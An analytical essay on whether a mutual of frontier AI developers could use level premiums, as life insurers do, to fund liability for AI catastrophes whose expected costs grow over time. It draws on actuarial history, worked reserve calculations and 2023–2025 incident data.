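# Level premiums for AI catastrophe liability: can contributions paid early finance losses that grow?

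## Liability and insurance for AI developers today

A level premium is a constant yearly payment for insurance whose cost rises from year to year. Life insurers have sold policies on this basis since the eighteenth century. A customer of thirty pays more than the risk of dying at that age justifies, the insurer invests the difference, and the same customer at seventy pays much less than cover would otherwise cost. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, may face costs that rise in a similar way as their systems grow more powerful and more people rely on them. In principle, they could pay into a common fund while expected losses are small and draw on it once losses have grown. How useful that would be depends on what developers owe when their systems cause damage, and on how much of that liability insurers are already willing to cover.

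Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one causes to others. If someone sues over a loss and a court holds the defendant responsible, for example because it was careless or sold a defective product, the defendant owes damages. Most businesses buy insurance against this. In return for a premium, the insurer promises to pay the damages up to a maximum, called the policy limit. The business must pay anything above the limit itself, along with any loss that falls under an exclusion, a clause that removes a whole kind of damage from coverage. Ordinary policies have long excluded war and nuclear accidents.

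A firm that cannot find an insurer, or thinks the price is too high, can self-insure by setting money aside. It can also set up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive keeps the money separate from the parent's other funds and can buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurers. Until the captive buys reinsurance, the parent still bears its own losses.

The policyholders of a mutual own the insurer and pay each member's losses from their pooled contributions. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction and better equipment for firefighters. Many of the largest US law firms share a mutual even though they compete fiercely, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) offered this as a precedent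 for AI developers.

### Why a developer may be unable to pay

Lawyers and economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. When damages bankrupt a company, its shareholders lose only their shares, and the victims do not receive full compensation. Once a loss is big enough to ruin the company, a loss ten times bigger costs its owners nothing extra, so they have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the bigger loss.

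Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus (*Form S-1*, 2026) on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic had earlier agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors in a copyright case. It could pay that sum about 87 times over, so it is not judgment-proof for a loss of that size. But if one of its systems contributed to an accident that did $1 trillion of damage, paying out all the money on hand would give victims only about thirteen cents for each dollar they had lost.

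If a developer went bankrupt, the victims would have to share its remaining money with its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company might normally raise money by selling shares, but their value would presumably collapse after the event that made it liable. A rich developer is therefore less reliable as a payer of very large damages than its wealth before the event suggests.

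Some harms cannot be compensated. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, so an insurance fund can matter only for losses that are large enough to ruin a developer but leave claimants, courts and a working financial system in place.

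Insurance narrows the gap between what a developer owes and what it can pay, because it puts the insurer's money behind the developer's. But the firms most likely to be judgment-proof have the weakest reason to buy it, since much of their premium would pay to protect strangers. Legislators faced the same problem with motorists, and nearly every US state now requires car owners to carry liability cover. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring the same of AI developers. Its main point is that insurers have a reason to assess risk honestly because they must pay for accidents, while private bodies that only certify developers have no money at stake. This is why car insurers fund crash-safety ratings.

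### The market in late 2026

In January, Trout (2026) described in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* how large insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, while many start-ups and a few specialist insurers hoped to fill the gap. The exclusions have since spread. Allen (2026) writes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that US state regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. Allen is mainly concerned about businesses that want to use AI, but a business without its own cover also has more reason to seek compensation from the developer when something goes wrong.

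Contracts also concentrate liability on AI suppliers. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were making similar promises. Trout and colleagues rightly read these commitments as a signal of quality, but the commitments also shift liability from many users to a few suppliers. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus includes uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

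Developers have bought little cover by comparison. The best-known figure, from autumn 2025, is for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The news outlet Semafor put the company's cover for emerging AI risks, bought through the insurance broker Aon, at as much as $300 million, but noted that sources disagreed. A person familiar with the policy, cited in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, said the true amount was much lower. Nobody disputed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also discussed self-insurance, which would mean setting aside part of its investors' money. Anthropic had already had to do something similar, paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

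In December 2025, Trout reported from conversations with insurers that cover for a frontier developer would cost about 6 to 10% of the policy limit, and that the market would probably fail at limits much above $500 million. That is a third of what Anthropic has agreed to pay in a single copyright case. A $500 million policy would cost between $30 million and $50 million a year. If every claim used up the whole limit, an insurer charging 10% would break even on one claim a decade, and an insurer charging 6% on one about every seventeen years, before expenses and any return on the capital it must hold. These intervals are not forecasts of how often claims will occur, because insurers add a margin when they cannot estimate a risk. The figures also come from conversations, which do not commit any insurer to write a policy.

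Trout is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up developing the standards, audits and risk models insurers would need to price AI risks. He has said that he finished the research behind his January article before he joined, and that the company did not fund it. His figures would, if anything, discourage a firm that hoped to sell very large policies, but they help the case for a special institution, which he favours.

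Insurers limit cover for AI developers to sums the developers could raise themselves in a week, because many claims could arrive together. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at Aon, said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Car insurers can cover thousands of crashes a year because the crashes are largely independent, so the yearly total changes little. But millions of customers may depend on one AI model, and a single flaw could cause all their claims in the same week. An insurer with policies across the economy might then have to pay the developer, its customers and their customers at once.

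Semafor compares AI insurance today with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers also struggled to price an unfamiliar threat. The comparison gives some grounds for optimism, since cyber insurance became a substantial business. But it grew partly by excluding the most correlated losses, such as those from large attacks by states, and these are the losses most similar to those from an AI catastrophe.

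Anthropic has disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it also told investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Companies write such passages defensively, because US law requires them to list what could go wrong and omissions invite lawsuits. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic has shopped for cover and knows what it could buy, and because Kalinich, who works in the insurance industry,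 gives much the same account.

### What the law makes developers pay for

A liability insurer pays only when the law makes its customer pay, and whether US law would make AI developers pay is far from settled. In autumn 2026, the Trump administration said it preferred relying on liability to introducing new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products and think existing law would do this better than new regulation. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On 9 October, after Anthropic had reported a breach, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately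 and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

It is unclear what existing law requires of AI developers. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability statutes may be too weak. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide blame between the company that trained a model and the customer that gave it instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it is unsettled whether developers have any legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm. An insurer therefore has to guess both how often AI systems will do damage and how often courts will hold the developer liable. A policy of relying on liability also assumes that the liable party can pay, which is its weakest assumption for the largest losses.

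Campaigners have proposed firmer law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for legislators to adopt, which includes thresholds for catastrophic harm. If a statute defines when an accident becomes a catastrophe, a fund can use the same threshold to decide which losses it pays, and its members can argue about the threshold before an accident instead of after it.

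Other proposals would make insurance compulsory. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes that frontier developers be required to carry private cover, that the industry run a pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and that the federal government reinsure extreme losses. Trout has argued for a mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves routine ones alone, encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual, and bars developers from complying through their own captive insurers. The two disagree over which losses a shared fund should carry. This matters for level premiums because a constant payment is easier to calculate for frequent, moderate claims, whose average is fairly steady, than for a catastrophe that could happen next spring or not for thirty years.

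### A mutual of frontier developers

The most developed plan for a shared body is *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published on 22 September 2026 in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that the frontier developers together own a mutual insurer. They consider the courts slow and poorly equipped for the subject. Most lawsuits, they say, end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, and no expert ever establishes what went wrong or how to prevent a recurrence. They argue that a mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research, because the members' own money would be at risk.

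All three have ties to AIUC, which would gain from a larger AI insurance market. Kvist, its chief executive, co-founded the company with Dattani. They also know the developers well. Kvist used to lead a product at Anthropic, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

Trout and colleagues make a respectable historical case that insurers can improve safety. Insurers paid for Underwriters' Laboratories when electricity was new and setting buildings on fire, and in 1959 they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, almost a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. Trout and colleagues credit the institute with part of the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though its share is hard to tell because roads, hospitals and drink-driving laws also improved. The example is also hard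 to apply to AI. Crashes and house fires happen every day, and insurers learned what to demand of carmakers and builders from an enormous number of claims. A mutual for AI catastrophes would start with no claims and, with luck, never have any. It would have to learn from near misses, which is perhaps the best argument for having the mutual review incidents, because competitors have little reason to show each other their near misses unless they also share the losses.

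Oxford Law Blogs describes a scheme that would make the AI industry jointly liable for damage that the responsible firm cannot pay for. This would make more money available to victims. It would also give each developer a stake in its rivals' conduct, which might slow the race between them. The firms might well set up a mutual voluntarily to protect themselves.

A mutual could charge its members each year for that year's expected losses, which would make it cheap to join now and expensive later if the risk grows. Anthropic's warnings to investors give some reason to think it will. According to Ortutay, the company said that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that systems with more autonomy might take harmful actions at scale. The mutual could instead collect little in advance and bill its members after a disaster, but by then one of them would probably be insolvent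 and the rest might be in difficulty for the same reason.

A mutual could instead charge a level premium. Members would overpay in the early years, and the surplus would sit in a fund that a bankrupt developer's other creditors could not reach. This is attractive while at least one developer holds $131 billion and the victims of a future accident have no claim on any of it. But if a catastrophe happened in the second year, the fund would hold only two years of contributions. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply level premiums to AI liability. The open questions are whether a mutual like the one Trout, Kvist and Dattani describe should collect constant contributions from the start, and which losses those contributions could be expected to pay for.

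## How a level premium spreads rising costs over time

The risk of death rises with age, so life insurance bought one year at a time gets more expensive. *The Business of Life Insurance* (Dawson, 1905), a consulting actuary's guide for the public, reproduces a standard American table of death rates. Of every 1,000 people aged 20, about eight died within a year, compared with ten at age 40, 27 at 60 and 144 at 80. An insurer charging only enough to cover its expected payouts would charge $7.81 for $1,000 of one-year cover at age 20 and $144.47 at age 80.

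Dawson objected that pricing this way would drive away healthy customers in old age, when the price was rising fastest. They would decide that the cover was a bad bet and drop it, while the sick would keep it. The insurer would then face a higher death rate than the one in its table and have to raise the price again. Dawson knew of no company that had managed to sell such cover at the higher ages. A level premium gives a healthy customer of 70 little reason to leave.

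### Dodson's lecture and the Equitable

The Amicable, a society that opened in London in the early 1700s, accepted members up to the age of 45 and charged them all the same fixed sum each year. Dawson writes that at the end of the year it divided the money among the beneficiaries of members who had died. Beneficiaries therefore received less if many members had died that year.

James Dodson, a London mathematician and schoolmaster, wanted to fix the payout as well. In a lecture of 1756 he calculated premiums that depended on a customer's age at entry and then stayed the same for life. He projected the whole fund's claims and tested how the results changed with different death rates and investment returns. The original text disappeared after Dodson died in November 1757, but the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, holds two handwritten copies.

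Dodson took his death rates from London's bills of mortality, the city's records of deaths, for 1728 to 1750, and assumed that money would earn 3% a year. Dawson gives more of the credit to Thomas Simpson, another mathematician who lectured on the subject. But the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries records that the new society's promoters chose Dodson's calculations as the basis for its premiums.

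When the promoters applied to Parliament for a charter, existing insurers objected that level premiums were a questionable experiment. The commissioners who examined the request agreed and advised against a charter. They thought the promoters should show their faith in the plan by putting up ample capital. In 1762 the promoters went ahead without a charter and formed a partnership with unlimited liability, the Society for Equitable Assurances on Lives and Survivorships.

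The Equitable flourished partly by luck. Its members died at a lower rate than its tables predicted, so its premiums were higher than necessary and it built up a surplus. Dawson thought that an error in the other direction might have held back level premiums for many years. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution in applying the method to a new field, since Dodson's tables were well off even though he had 23 years of deaths in a large city to work from.

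### Societies that kept no reserve

A century later, many Americans decided they could do without a reserve. Dawson, in *Assessment Life Insurance*, an 1896 history and critique, traces the movement to the Ancient Order of United Workmen. A blacksmith in Meadville, Pennsylvania, founded it just after the Civil War, mainly as a labour union. Whenever a member died, the order collected an equal payment, or assessment, from every living member to pay the benefit.

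Supporters of assessment societies called the insurers' reserves "the fifth wheel of a wagon" and said a dollar was best left in the pocket of the man who had made it. They had a fair grievance, because insurers on the level plan often kept a large part of a customer's overpayments when he stopped paying. Dawson believed that this practice did much to create the assessment system. Assessment insurance was also cheap, with the order's members paying an average of $9.84 each in assessments in 1892. According to Dawson, such societies at one time sold at least half of the life insurance in the United States.

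An assessment society in its original form could hardly become insolvent, because it promised only what it could collect. Members still expected the full sum, and they expected the yearly cost to stabilize because young recruits would keep the average age from rising. But a 20-year-old member paid as much as a 60-year-old, whose risk of dying was more than three times higher. As the membership aged and assessments became more frequent, younger members found they could get the same protection for less from a newer society and left.

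*Life Insurance*, a university textbook (Huebner, 1923), reproduces the record of one society that shrank from 62,457 members to 16,894 in eleven years, while its death rate rose from 12.5 to 33.9 per 1,000. These figures imply that annual deaths fell from about 780 to about 570, yet each remaining member's share of the cost nearly tripled.

Some societies began to charge older recruits more, but this only slowed the decline, because a man who joined at 40 still paid the rate for a 40-year-old when he was 60. The historian Sharon Ann Murphy writes that most assessment companies had collapsed or reorganised as mutuals by the turn of the century. Fraternal orders such as the United Workmen lasted longer, because their members had ties besides the insurance. But when they reformed, they had to make up for decades of low charges, and Huebner notes that adequate rates would often have been an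 unbearable burden on the oldest members.

A mutual that billed AI developers only after a loss would resemble an assessment society, but it might not fail in the same way. Young members of assessment societies could leave for a newer society because their own risk was still low. If more capable systems raise the risk for every developer at once, a new mutual would be no cheaper than the old one. The history of assessment societies is better evidence that a reserve is hard to start late. Members who have paid little for years resist paying more, and by then the costs that the reserve should have covered are already due.

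### Calculating the premium

Actuaries set a level premium by the equivalence principle, which requires that, at the start of the contract, the expected premiums and the expected payouts have the same present value. Present value is what a future payment is worth today. If money earns 4% a year, $100 due in a year has a present value of $96.15, because $96.15 invested now would grow to $100 by then. *Premium Calculation*, a set of lecture notes for actuarial students, expresses the same principle by setting the premium so that the insurer's expected loss is zero, where the loss is the present value of what the insurer pays out minus the present value of what it receives.

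The principle works for any pattern of costs. Banos's *Life Insurance and Finance* uses it to price a pension for a 30-year-old who will retire at 70 on 200,000 Norwegian kroner a year. With interest at 3%, and allowing for the chance of dying early, the customer pays the same premium of about 37,800 kroner every year until retirement, although the insurer pays out nothing until then.

Suppose the members of a mutual of AI developers agree to a ten-year term. The mutual expects to pay $100 million in claims in the first year, and this expected cost grows by 40% a year, reaching about $2.07 billion in the tenth. The fund earns 4% interest. To keep the arithmetic simple, all premiums and claims fall due on the last day of each year. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of AI risk.

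Write cₜ for the expected cost in year t, i for the interest rate and n for the number of years. Write v for 1/(1 + i), the present value of one dollar due in a year. A dollar due in t years is then worth vᵗ today. The costs together have a present value of vc₁ + v²c₂ + … + vⁿcₙ. A constant premium P, due on the same dates, has a present value of P(v + v² + … + vⁿ). Setting the two equal gives:

P = (vc₁ + v²c₂ + … + vⁿcₙ) / (v + v² + … + vⁿ)

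or, more briefly, P = Σvᵗcₜ / Σvᵗ. In the example the costs have a present value of $5,150 million and the sum below the line is 8.11, so the premium is about $635 million a year. If the members preferred to pay everything at the outset, they would need the whole $5.15 billion.

The formula is a weighted average of the yearly costs, with less weight on the later ones. The ordinary average is $698 million. Members pay $63 million a year less than this because the fund earns interest on their early overpayments. A level premium mostly changes when members pay and reduces the total only modestly. Over ten years, the mutual expects to pay out $6.98 billion, of which members contribute $6.35 billion.

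The $635 million is a net premium, which covers only expected claims. A real insurer would also have to charge for expenses and a margin against bad luck. *Policy Values* (Valdez, 2015) gives the example of a $10,000 life policy on which expenses alone raise the yearly premium from $65.59 to $87.21, an increase of about a third.

### Two ways to measure the reserve

Because members overpay at first, the mutual must hold the excess in reserve until it needs the money. Huebner reports that 288 life insurance companies in the United States held reserves of $6.2 billion at the end of 1921, equal to nearly 80% of their assets.

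Actuaries can calculate the reserve by looking back or by looking forward. The backward calculation takes all the premiums so far, subtracts all the costs so far, and adds interest on each amount from the date it fell due. If Vₜ is the reserve at the end of year t, then:

Vₜ = (P − c₁)(1 + i)ᵗ⁻¹ + (P − c₂)(1 + i)ᵗ⁻² + … + (P − cₜ)

The forward calculation takes the present value of the costs still to come and subtracts the present value of the premiums still to come. What remains is the part of the future costs that future premiums will not cover:

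Vₜ = v(cₜ₊₁ − P) + v²(cₜ₊₂ − P) + … + vⁿ⁻ᵗ(cₙ − P)

At the end of year 6 in the example, past premiums with interest come to $4,212 million and past costs with interest to $1,740 million, a difference of $2,472 million. At the same date, the remaining costs have a present value of $4,777 million and the remaining premiums $2,305 million, which is also a difference of $2,472 million.

The two always agree if events follow the forecast, and the proof is short. By the equivalence principle, the present values of the yearly differences between premium and cost add up to zero over the whole term:

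v(P − c₁) + v²(P − c₂) + … + vⁿ(P − cₙ) = 0

We keep the terms up to year t on the left and move the later ones to the right, which changes their signs. We then multiply both sides by (1 + i)ᵗ to convert values at the start of the contract into values at the end of year t. The left side is now the backward formula and the right side is the forward one. Nica's *Reserves* gives the equivalent proof for life policies and states that it requires the insurer to have set the premium by the equivalence principle and to use the same assumptions about costs and interest in all the calculations.

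Actual claims and interest never match the forecast exactly. If the mutual puts the actual figures into the backward formula, the result is the fund balance, the money it has. The reserve is still the forward figure, the money it should have. If no developer had a claim in the first six years and the forecast for the last four did not change, the balance would be $4.21 billion and the reserve would still be $2.47 billion. After one very large claim, the balance could be far below the reserve.

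Huebner explains why American states made life insurers hold the forward amount. A life insurer cannot cancel a policy or raise its premium, so the insurer's solvency depends on whether it can pay what it still owes. If the fund is short, having collected the right premiums in the past does not help.

### The example year by year

The backward formula leads to a simple rule for moving from one year to the next:

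Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁(1 + i) + P − cₜ

Take last year's reserve, add a year's interest, add the premium and subtract the year's expected cost. The reserve starts at zero. Applying the rule ten times gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest million:

| Year | Expected cost | Premium | Interest on the reserve | Reserve at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 635 | 0 | 535 |
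| 2 | 140 | 635 | 21 | 1,051 |
| 3 | 196 | 635 | 42 | 1,532 |
| 4 | 274 | 635 | 61 | 1,954 |
| 5 | 384 | 635 | 78 | 2,283 |
| 6 | 538 | 635 | 91 | 2,472 |
| 7 | 753 | 635 | 99 | 2,453 |
| 8 | 1,054 | 635 | 98 | 2,132 |
| 9 | 1,476 | 635 | 85 | 1,376 |
| 10 | 2,066 | 635 | 55 | 0 |

In the first year, members pay more than six times the expected cost. The expected cost first exceeds the premium in year 7, but the reserve shrinks only slightly that year because $99 million of interest covers most of the $118 million shortfall. After that, the reserve shrinks quickly. About two thirds of all expected costs come in the last three years, when even the peak reserve of $2.47 billion would cover little more than one year's claims. In year 10, the premium covers less than a third of the expected cost.

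Dawson's test of any level premium is that the fund should have nothing left after paying its last claim if deaths and interest follow the forecast exactly. Huebner's book applies this test to 74,173 people aged 45, each with a $1,000 policy. Each pays $29.67 a year, which brings in $2.2 million at the start of the first year. Interest at 3% adds $66,000, death claims take $828,000, and the fund ends the year with $1.44 million, or $19.61 for each survivor. Fifty years later, three people are left to pay premiums. When they die, the fund is within $20 of zero, and the difference comes from rounding.

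Life insurers' calculations differ from the example in two details. Customers pay at the start of the year, so each premium earns interest before any claims fall due. The group also shrinks as people die, so actuaries calculate the reserve per policy by dividing the fund among the survivors, as Valdez does in his version of the rule.

A bigger difference is how fast costs grow. Between the ages of 32 and 62, the death rates in Dawson's table rise by an average of about 4.4% a year, so the risk doubles roughly every sixteen years. In the AI example, the cost doubles about every two years. Dawson reprints figures by the insurance reformer Elizur Wright for a man who buys a policy at 32. The man's net premium is a little more than twice the first year's cost of insurance, and that cost takes about thirty years to exceed the premium. Members of the AI mutual must pay much further above cost in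 the early years, and the mutual has only six years to build its reserve.

### Conditions for the method to work

The mutual needs to forecast the cost in every year of the term before it can set the first premium. Life insurers can forecast from tables based on the deaths of many thousands of policyholders. Developers would have to agree on a growth rate for a risk with hardly any history, and an error would compound every year. They could reserve the right to change the premium as they learned more, but then they would no longer be promising each other a constant premium.

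The calculation also needs an end date. A life policy has a natural one because everybody dies, and Dawson's table stops at 95. A developer's liability has no natural end, so the members would have to choose a date, and the premium depends heavily on their choice. With the same costs and interest, a nine-year term would need $505 million a year and an eleven-year term $802 million. In the example, the reserve is empty after the tenth year. If costs kept growing at 40%, the level premium for the next ten years would be about $18.4 billion a year. A level premium postpones the full price of a growing risk until the term ends, but a life insurer's customer never has to pay that price because the policy lasts until death.

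Like car insurance, the method relies on many independent risks. In Huebner's group of 74,173 people, the expected number of deaths in the first year is 828. If the deaths are independent, the actual number will usually be within about 60 (7%) of that. Furrer (2023), in *Introduction to actuarial mathematics*, calls this variation unsystematic. It shrinks relative to the total as the number of customers grows. Adding customers does not reduce systematic risk, which affects everyone at once, as a pandemic or a flaw in a widely used AI model would. A mutual of frontier developers would also have only a handful of members. An expected cost of $100 million could mean a hundred claims of about $1 million each, or a 1% chance of a single $10 billion loss. The formula gives the same premium for both, but the fund is likely to have enough money when the claims arrive only in the first case.

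Finally, members have to keep paying. Life insurers set premiums that allow for customers dying, because their tables predict how many will be alive to pay each year. The example makes no allowance for developers that go bankrupt, merge or decide to leave. At the end of year 6, the mutual needs $4.78 billion, in present value, for the claims it still expects. Its reserve is then at its highest but covers only about half of that amount, and members still owe the rest.

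## Whether the future costs of AI incidents can be estimated and averaged

Every figure in the ten-year example follows from the guesses that expected costs start at $100 million and grow by 40% a year. An error in the starting figure changes the correct premium proportionally, so if costs are double the forecast in every year, the correct premium is double too. An error in the growth rate does more harm, and it is hardest to see in the early years, when correcting it would cost least.

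*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that an insurable risk should meet, including that somebody can assess how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Insurers already do this for some AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those reflected in a model's training data. But the mutual has to be roughly right about losses in all ten years, rather than only the coming year like an insurer that sells one-year policies.

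### Four factors behind the cost

A year's expected cost is the product of four factors: how much people use AI systems, how many incidents occur per unit of use, the average loss per incident, and the share of those losses for which developers are liable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers base their prices on the first three, but a liability fund also needs the fourth.

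Growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose usage doubles in a year, incidents per unit of use fall by 50%, the average loss rises by 40% and the liable share stays the same. Expected cost then grows by 40%, as in the example. If incidents per unit of use fell by only 40%, expected cost would grow by 68%. A forecaster therefore needs good estimates of all four trends, and only usage has anything close to a reliable record.

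### Incidents and usage since 2023

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, contains the most serious attempt so far to measure the second factor. Trout and others at AIUC wrote it with more than twenty contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers, though the contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. AIUC wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, but no public source gives such a rate. It therefore built separate indexes of incidents and usage, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared their growth.

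The incident index is the average of four series:

- reports in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from the news
- OpenAI's disclosures of complaints received, content moderated and material reported to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and similar reports
- lawsuits involving generative AI, of which AIUC counted 173 filed between 2023 and 2025

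The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. AIUC gave business spending double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. AIUC recalculated the ratio 45 times, each time leaving out a different combination of one or two of the series, and it fell in 44 of them. The exception came from a gap in the 2023 data.

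That is good news about the technology, but a fund pays for incidents, and these nearly quadrupled in two years, growing about 94% a year. The growth rate depends heavily on which series go into the index. Without OpenAI's disclosures the incident index reaches only 2.54, or 59% growth a year, and without the AI Incident Database it reaches 5.94, or 144% a year. If costs started at $100 million and grew for ten years, the level premium would be about $1.6 billion at the lower rate and about $44 billion at the higher rate. Neither rate is likely to last a decade, but a forecaster who relied on this index would get premiums that differ 28-fold depending on which of these two sources was left out.

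Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the data. A company that spends more on detecting abuse finds more of it, so its incident count can rise while its product gets safer. Some of the counted incidents are harms that the company prevented. The press reports more incidents when AI is a popular topic, and businesses have good reason to keep their failures quiet. In the usage data, newer models process far more text to answer the same question, and Google's total includes AI that runs on every search. Several series have no figures for 2023, and the whole trend is based on three yearly data points.

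When AIUC compared publicly reported incidents with business spending on AI, the rate fell by 91% in two years. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation count grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the rate fell by only an eighth, though better detection may hide a larger improvement. A decline is believable, but its speed, which the premium formula depends on, is close to unknown.

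### Larger losses and data that go stale

The third factor, loss per incident, seems to be rising. Trout and colleagues begin their account with Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022 that a customer relied on. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company blamed for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, which makes a much larger loss from a single accident possible.

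These cases are evidence about the largest losses, but expected cost depends on the average loss. The largest loss on record tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even when the typical incident stays the same size. Public incident databases rarely give a cost in dollars, so nobody outside the insurers can calculate the average or its trend. The stronger argument for rising severity is that an agent that moves money or changes software can do damage before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot that answers questions can mislead a customer.

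Claims will eventually provide better figures, but those figures may describe AI systems that no longer exist. Trout and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, if a claim takes two years to settle, the newest agents will by then handle tasks 64 times as long as the agent in the claim could. Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can enter the frontier AI market in the usual way, by selling small policies, waiting for losses and refining the price.

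One proposal is for insurers to test the systems directly. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in realistic conditions, and red teaming, where testers try to make it misbehave, gives an idea of how badly it can fail. These tests are a sensible way to price next year's policy because they apply to the system the customer is running now. They help much less with a level premium, because nobody can test in year 1 the systems that developers will release in year 8.

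The liable share, the fourth factor, can change greatly within a year for reasons unrelated to the technology, as two California bills show. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, focuses on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that it caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The cap applies to the state's penalties, so victims can still sue for more.

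### Why expected costs might fall

Other dangerous activities became much safer once people collected the data and acted on it. Trout and colleagues cite American anaesthetists, whose malpractice premiums were rising in the 1970s. Their professional society and insurers pooled confidential claims, worked out what was killing patients, and cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting standards. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000 by the 1990s. Premiums also fell substantially, even though the average payment per successful claim rose. AI could likewise become cheaper to insure if incidents became rarer, even if each one caused larger losses.

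AI developers can also learn faster than most industries. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of designing a product, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear power plants. They offer the comparison as a possibility rather than a prediction.

The number of incidents falls only if safety improves faster than usage grows. Unlike the number of anaesthetics that doctors give, AIUC's usage index slightly more than quadrupled each year. At that pace, incidents per unit of use would have to fall by about 77% a year to keep the number of incidents constant, but in AIUC's figures they fell by about 56% a year. Usage growth must slow eventually, since ten years at the same pace would multiply usage more than two million times. If safety kept improving after growth slowed, expected costs could decline.

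A level premium based on growth of 40% would then have charged the members far too much. If costs grew by only 10% a year, the mutual would collect $6.35 billion over the term, pay claims of $1.59 billion, and finish with about $5.8 billion including interest. A change in the law could have a similar effect. If a new liability limit halved every cost after year 5, the mutual would already hold $2.28 billion and could cut the premium from $635 million to about $61 million for the remaining five years. If the members had known about the limit from the beginning, they would have paid about $376 million a year throughout. The mutual could return a surplus to its members, but only those that stayed would benefit from a lower premium.

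If costs fell by 10% a year from the start, the level premium would be $67 million and the first year's cost $100 million, so the fund would begin in debt and have to repay it from later premiums. Members that expect costs to fall should instead pay each year's cost as it comes.

### How much the growth rate matters

The premium responds violently to the growth rate. All the figures below, in millions of dollars, assume a first-year cost of $100 million, a ten-year term and 4% interest:

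| Yearly growth in expected cost | Cost in year 3 | Cost in year 10 | Level premium |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 121 | 236 | 155 |
| 40% | 196 | 2,066 | 635 |
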